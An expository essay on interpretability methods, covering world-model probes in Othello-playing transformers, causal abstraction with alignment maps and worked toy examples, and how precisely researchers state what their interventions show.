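The Othello network also shows that a network can represent the right state but compute it differently from the way the world produces it. In the game, each board comes from the previous board and one move. The network is a transformer with eight layers, and a transformer can pass information from one move's position to a later one only once per layer. This network therefore can't compute the board after 50 moves by applying 50 updates in a row, and has to combine the earlier moves more in parallel.

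### What later work found in Othello

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. According to the usual account of the original network, described in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Other researchers found a neuron that does part of this updating. When a move traps the opponent's discs, the neuron fires and flips them in the network's representation. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that careful studies also found many brittle rules of thumb, so the board explains only part of what the network does.

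The training data matter as well. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also trained a network on championship games, and a nonlinear probe read its board with 9.4% error. But when Vafa and colleagues tested a network trained on championship games, it accepted a move after one opening and rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When they replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. As with the inductive bias probe, being able to read the state from a network did not guarantee that the network treated identical states alike.

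*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, November 2026) examines the rules of the game rather than the board. Linear probes on the original network could distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify whether an illegal move used an occupied square, trapped no discs or belonged to the other player. A simpler detector, which needs no labels and measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next, scored a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether editing the activations could make the network break a particular rule, so these results show that an analyst can read this information from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

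### Matching a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction extends these tests from single variables to a whole SCM. The analyst proposes a small SCM without noise, usually called an algorithm, and checks whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm does. This requires an alignment map. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, define it, an alignment map is an invertible function φ that turns the activations of a layer into an equally long list of new numbers. The analyst assigns some of these numbers to each variable of the algorithm and then swaps them between runs:

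1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Apply φ to both sets of activations, and replace the base's numbers for one variable with the source's.
3. Undo φ and let the rest of the network run.
4. In the algorithm, keep the base input but set the same variable to the value it has for the source.
5. Check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the outputs agree.

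For a small example, let a network predict a meter reading from the heater h, the sunshine s and an error c that makes the meter read too high. Each is 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm is

T := 2h + s
M := T + c.

The network has one hidden layer with two units and returns their average:

u_1 = 2h + s + 2c
u_2 = 2h + s.

The second unit always equals the temperature T, so a probe would read T from it perfectly. Suppose the base has h = 0, s = 1 and c = 1, and the source has h = 1, s = 1 and c = 0. The source has T = 3, so the algorithm predicts a reading of 3 + 1 = 4 after the swap. Copying only the second unit from the source gives activations of 3 and 3, and a reading of 3 instead of 4. Over all pairs of inputs, this swap gives the predicted reading only when the base and the source have the same temperature, so its accuracy is 25%.

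The swap fails because the first unit also carries the temperature. The map φ(u_1, u_2) = (u_2, u_1 − u_2) separates the temperature from the meter error. Copying the new first number gives (3, 2), which converts back to activations of 5 and 3 and gives a reading of 4. With this map, the accuracy is 100%.

### When almost any algorithm fits

The same network can also match a different algorithm, which adds the sunshine to the meter error before it considers the heater:

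V := s + c
M := 2h + V.

No linear map works, because any linear combination of the units that includes the sunshine also includes the heater. But the eight possible inputs produce eight different pairs of activations, so a nonlinear map can determine the input from the activations and store h in one number and the pair (s, c) in the other. Swapping the second number and inverting the map gives the activations for the base's heater with the source's sunshine and meter error. The network then returns the right reading 100% of the time, as before. Most of the computation needed to find V now happens in the map instead of the network.

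Sutter and colleagues prove that with no restriction on the alignment map, this trick can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The inputs must be countable, as pieces of text are, and different inputs must always produce different activations. Every layer must be able to lead to every output, and the network must have enough room to compute the algorithm's variables in order.

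Their experiments also aligned the proposed algorithm with networks that couldn't do the task. In one test, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should answer "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, it matched untrained language models perfectly. It also matched trained models too small to learn the task, though less accurately. An accurate match is therefore weak evidence about a network when the map is flexible enough to supply the answer.

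Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a similar problem without such powerful maps. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They found:

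- 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when the researchers removed the rest of the network;
- an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates;
- 159 perfect alignments with just two candidate algorithms, including some for each.

Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. These are toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a large one. But the last few small layers alone of a bigger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

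### Narrowing the possibilities

The most common reply to these results is to restrict the map. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require the analyst to choose in advance a class of simple functions, such as linear ones. In the meter example, this excludes the second algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps tracked the language models' real performance during training more closely than flexible ones did. But they point out that some information may be stored nonlinearly, and an analyst who allows only linear maps would miss it. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

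Testing on new inputs helps with this dilemma, because a map that only memorises inputs should fail on unfamiliar ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. In the meter example, the linear map still works for a stronger heater setting, h = 2, but the lookup that supports the second algorithm has no entry for that setting until the analyst adds one. An ordinary held-out test set is not enough, because flexible maps did well on unseen sentences that used familiar names.

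A third safeguard is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network. If the same kind of map works equally well there, the result can't be evidence of anything the network learned. The Othello probes passed this check, and the flexible maps for the language models failed it.

None of these safeguards guarantees a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues used simple maps and still found hundreds of alignments. They doubt that choosing the sparsest circuit would make the explanation unique, since one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a different explanation. They also consider the pragmatic reply that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable if the goal is only to control the network on familiar inputs, but less so if the goal is to predict what it will do in a new situation, where the explanations may disagree.

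### Stating what an experiment could show

Joshi and colleagues argue that many disagreements about network internals arise because researchers don't specify their claims precisely. They ask researchers to state the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the class of interventions that would reveal it, and the equivalence class of explanations that would still fit the results.

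Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests, and they ask about refusal at each level of Pearl's hierarchy.

| Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer helps to produce refusal, since something in an earlier layer may affect both |
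| Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works against new ways of tricking the model |
| On one prompt that tricked the model, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

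Joshi and colleagues consider claims of the third kind largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about a specific edit to the activations, because an analyst can rerun the network on the same prompt with the same random numbers, which is impossible with a patient who has already taken a drug. Their objection does apply to claims about concepts, such as what the model would have answered if it had represented the request as harmful. Testing such a claim requires knowing which activations represent the concept, and that depends on the alignment map.

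In this framework, the estimand for the Othello result was the change in the predicted moves when one disc changes colour, and the interventions were edits at one position in a range of layers. The equivalence class includes every description of the network that predicts the same results for those edits. It probably contains more than one description, given how well a probe from another variant worked in the *MetaOthello* experiments.

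Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on network internals to see how often claims go beyond the evidence. They compared the level of the method behind each claim with the level the claim's wording implied. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% allowed a stronger reading than the method supported, and 12.4% were two levels too high. In a typical case, a paper reported a probe result by saying that the model "encodes" something.

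These figures depend on how Joshi and colleagues interpreted ordinary words. They treated "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read the variable. They also scored hedged claims as if they were unhedged. When they stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional verbs or on "the" in phrases like "the circuit", the share fell to 47.0%. Language models assigned most of the labels, with only moderate agreement between models. The study is better evidence that these papers are easy to misunderstand than that half of their findings are wrong.

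### Does the test assume its conclusion?

Richens and colleagues, who recover a model from an agent's choices rather than its activations, raise a more basic objection in a footnote. Researchers often infer that an agent has a world model because editing its internal state changes its behaviour as if the world had changed. Expecting this consistency, they argue, means assuming that the agent behaves well under interventions. Richens and Everitt proved that such an agent must have a causal model, so the inference "risks circular reasoning".

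The charge is fair when researchers assume the consistency. They can do this by training an alignment map to make the swaps succeed and then citing those same swaps as evidence. They can also do it by treating every failed edit as badly made, because then no result could count against the world model.

But consistency can be measured instead of assumed. Li, Hopkins and colleagues did this, and the network could have failed their test by ignoring the edited board. An argument whose premise implies its conclusion is valid, and it is circular only if the conclusion is the only reason to believe the premise.

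The objection also seems to overestimate what the test shows. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns changes to the environment, while these experiments change the network. The heater network responds consistently to edits of its meter feature, always raising its predicted temperature by half as much as the feature rises. This response is right if a higher reading is merely observed, but wrong if somebody has moved the needle. So a network can pass the internal test without having a causal model of the room. Interventional consistency therefore doesn't determine the world's graph, which is a more serious problem than presupposing it.

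### Matching edits inside with interventions outside

To connect the two graphs, an analyst must compare each edit inside the network with the corresponding intervention in the environment. The table makes this comparison for the heater network and for a second network that simulates the chain. The second network receives only the heater setting H, calculates a temperature of 2H, and then calculates the meter reading from that temperature. The table shows how much the predicted temperature changes when the analyst raises one feature by 1 and holds the network's other inputs fixed, and what happens in the real room.

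| Variable raised by 1 | Network that predicts from heater and meter | Network that simulates the chain | Real room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Meter | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the second network's edits match the real interventions, but a careless test of the heater could miss the difference. If somebody turns up the real heater by 1, the meter rises by 2 on average. If the first network then receives the new reading, its prediction correctly rises by 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, but only because the reading is itself an effect of the intervention. The analyst therefore has to withhold the results of the intervention from the network until it has made its prediction.

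A fair comparison could go as follows:

1. Choose the variables, the time step and a simple class of alignment maps, and fit the map on one set of inputs.
2. On new inputs, edit one variable inside the network and record the predicted change in every other variable.
3. Make the same change in the environment on randomly chosen runs.
4. Compare the sizes of the changes.
5. Repeat the analysis with an untrained network, and with edits of the same size in random directions.

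If the changes don't match, the map or the network's model of the world may be wrong. Interchange tests can help tell which. If the map predicts the results of new swaps inside the network but not the results of real interventions, the map is probably right and the network's model of the causes is probably wrong. If the map fails to predict the swaps too, the analyst can learn little about the map or the network's model from the comparison with the environment.

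In Othello, the rules determine what would happen if somebody turned over a disc, so nobody has to carry out the third step. The edits by Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore link the network to the game, because the network's predictions changed as the legal moves would have changed on a real board. This supports the arrow from the board to the legal moves. The arrows from one board to the next need a different test, in which the analyst edits a disc, plays several more moves and checks whether the network's later boards follow from the edited one. The network might fail this test, because at every turn it can rebuild the board from the full list of moves, which doesn't include the edit. It would then compute which moves a board allows without having an equation that turns one board into the next.
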